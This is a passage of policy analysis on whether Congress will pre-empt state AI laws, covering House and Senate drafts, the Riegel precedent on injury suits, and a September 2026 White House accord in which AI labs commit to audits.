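Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws by passing a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump's December 2025 executive order relies on Justice Department lawsuits against state AI laws, because an order cannot itself cancel a state statute.

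Later proposals offer the states something in return for preemption. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a House draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would presumably suspend much of Senate Bill 53. State rules on hiring or therapy would be more likely to survive because they target use. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

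*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger draft from September. Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. This could be a good trade for people worried about disasters but a bad one for a job applicant in Illinois if "AI laws" includes the state's rules on discriminatory hiring software, because a federal power to block models would not change how that software ranks her.

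Federal approval of AI models could also block injury suits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a clause in federal device law bars many state-law claims over the safety of medical devices with premarket approval. If Congress created an approval process for models and included a similar clause, families like those suing OpenAI in San Francisco could lose their claims, and the review would not compensate anyone.

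Neither draft has become law, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse. For now, a developer that wants one national rule has a reason to support model-level regulation, because it is the concession most likely to win pre-emption of state laws. If Congress sets weak federal duties, that deal could leave the country with weaker rules on the model than California has.

### The White House accord

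On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. They promised internal controls on what their models can do, independent audits, and oversight by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism.

The companies have since accepted deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

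Under the four-part test, the accord covers the right models and names the responsible companies, but it lets each company set its own standards and specifies no penalty. An audit is also of little use until someone decides what the auditor should measure and who may read the result.

It could still affect the law. Legislators who want to avoid a difficult vote can point to it as a reason to wait. But once six large developers have auditors and written controls, a seventh with neither would find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim. The FTC or a state could also treat a broken public promise as deceptive. This would be easier with the promise to hire an auditor by 31 December than with the one about board review, which commits the companies only to "aim to hold" a meeting by the end of January.
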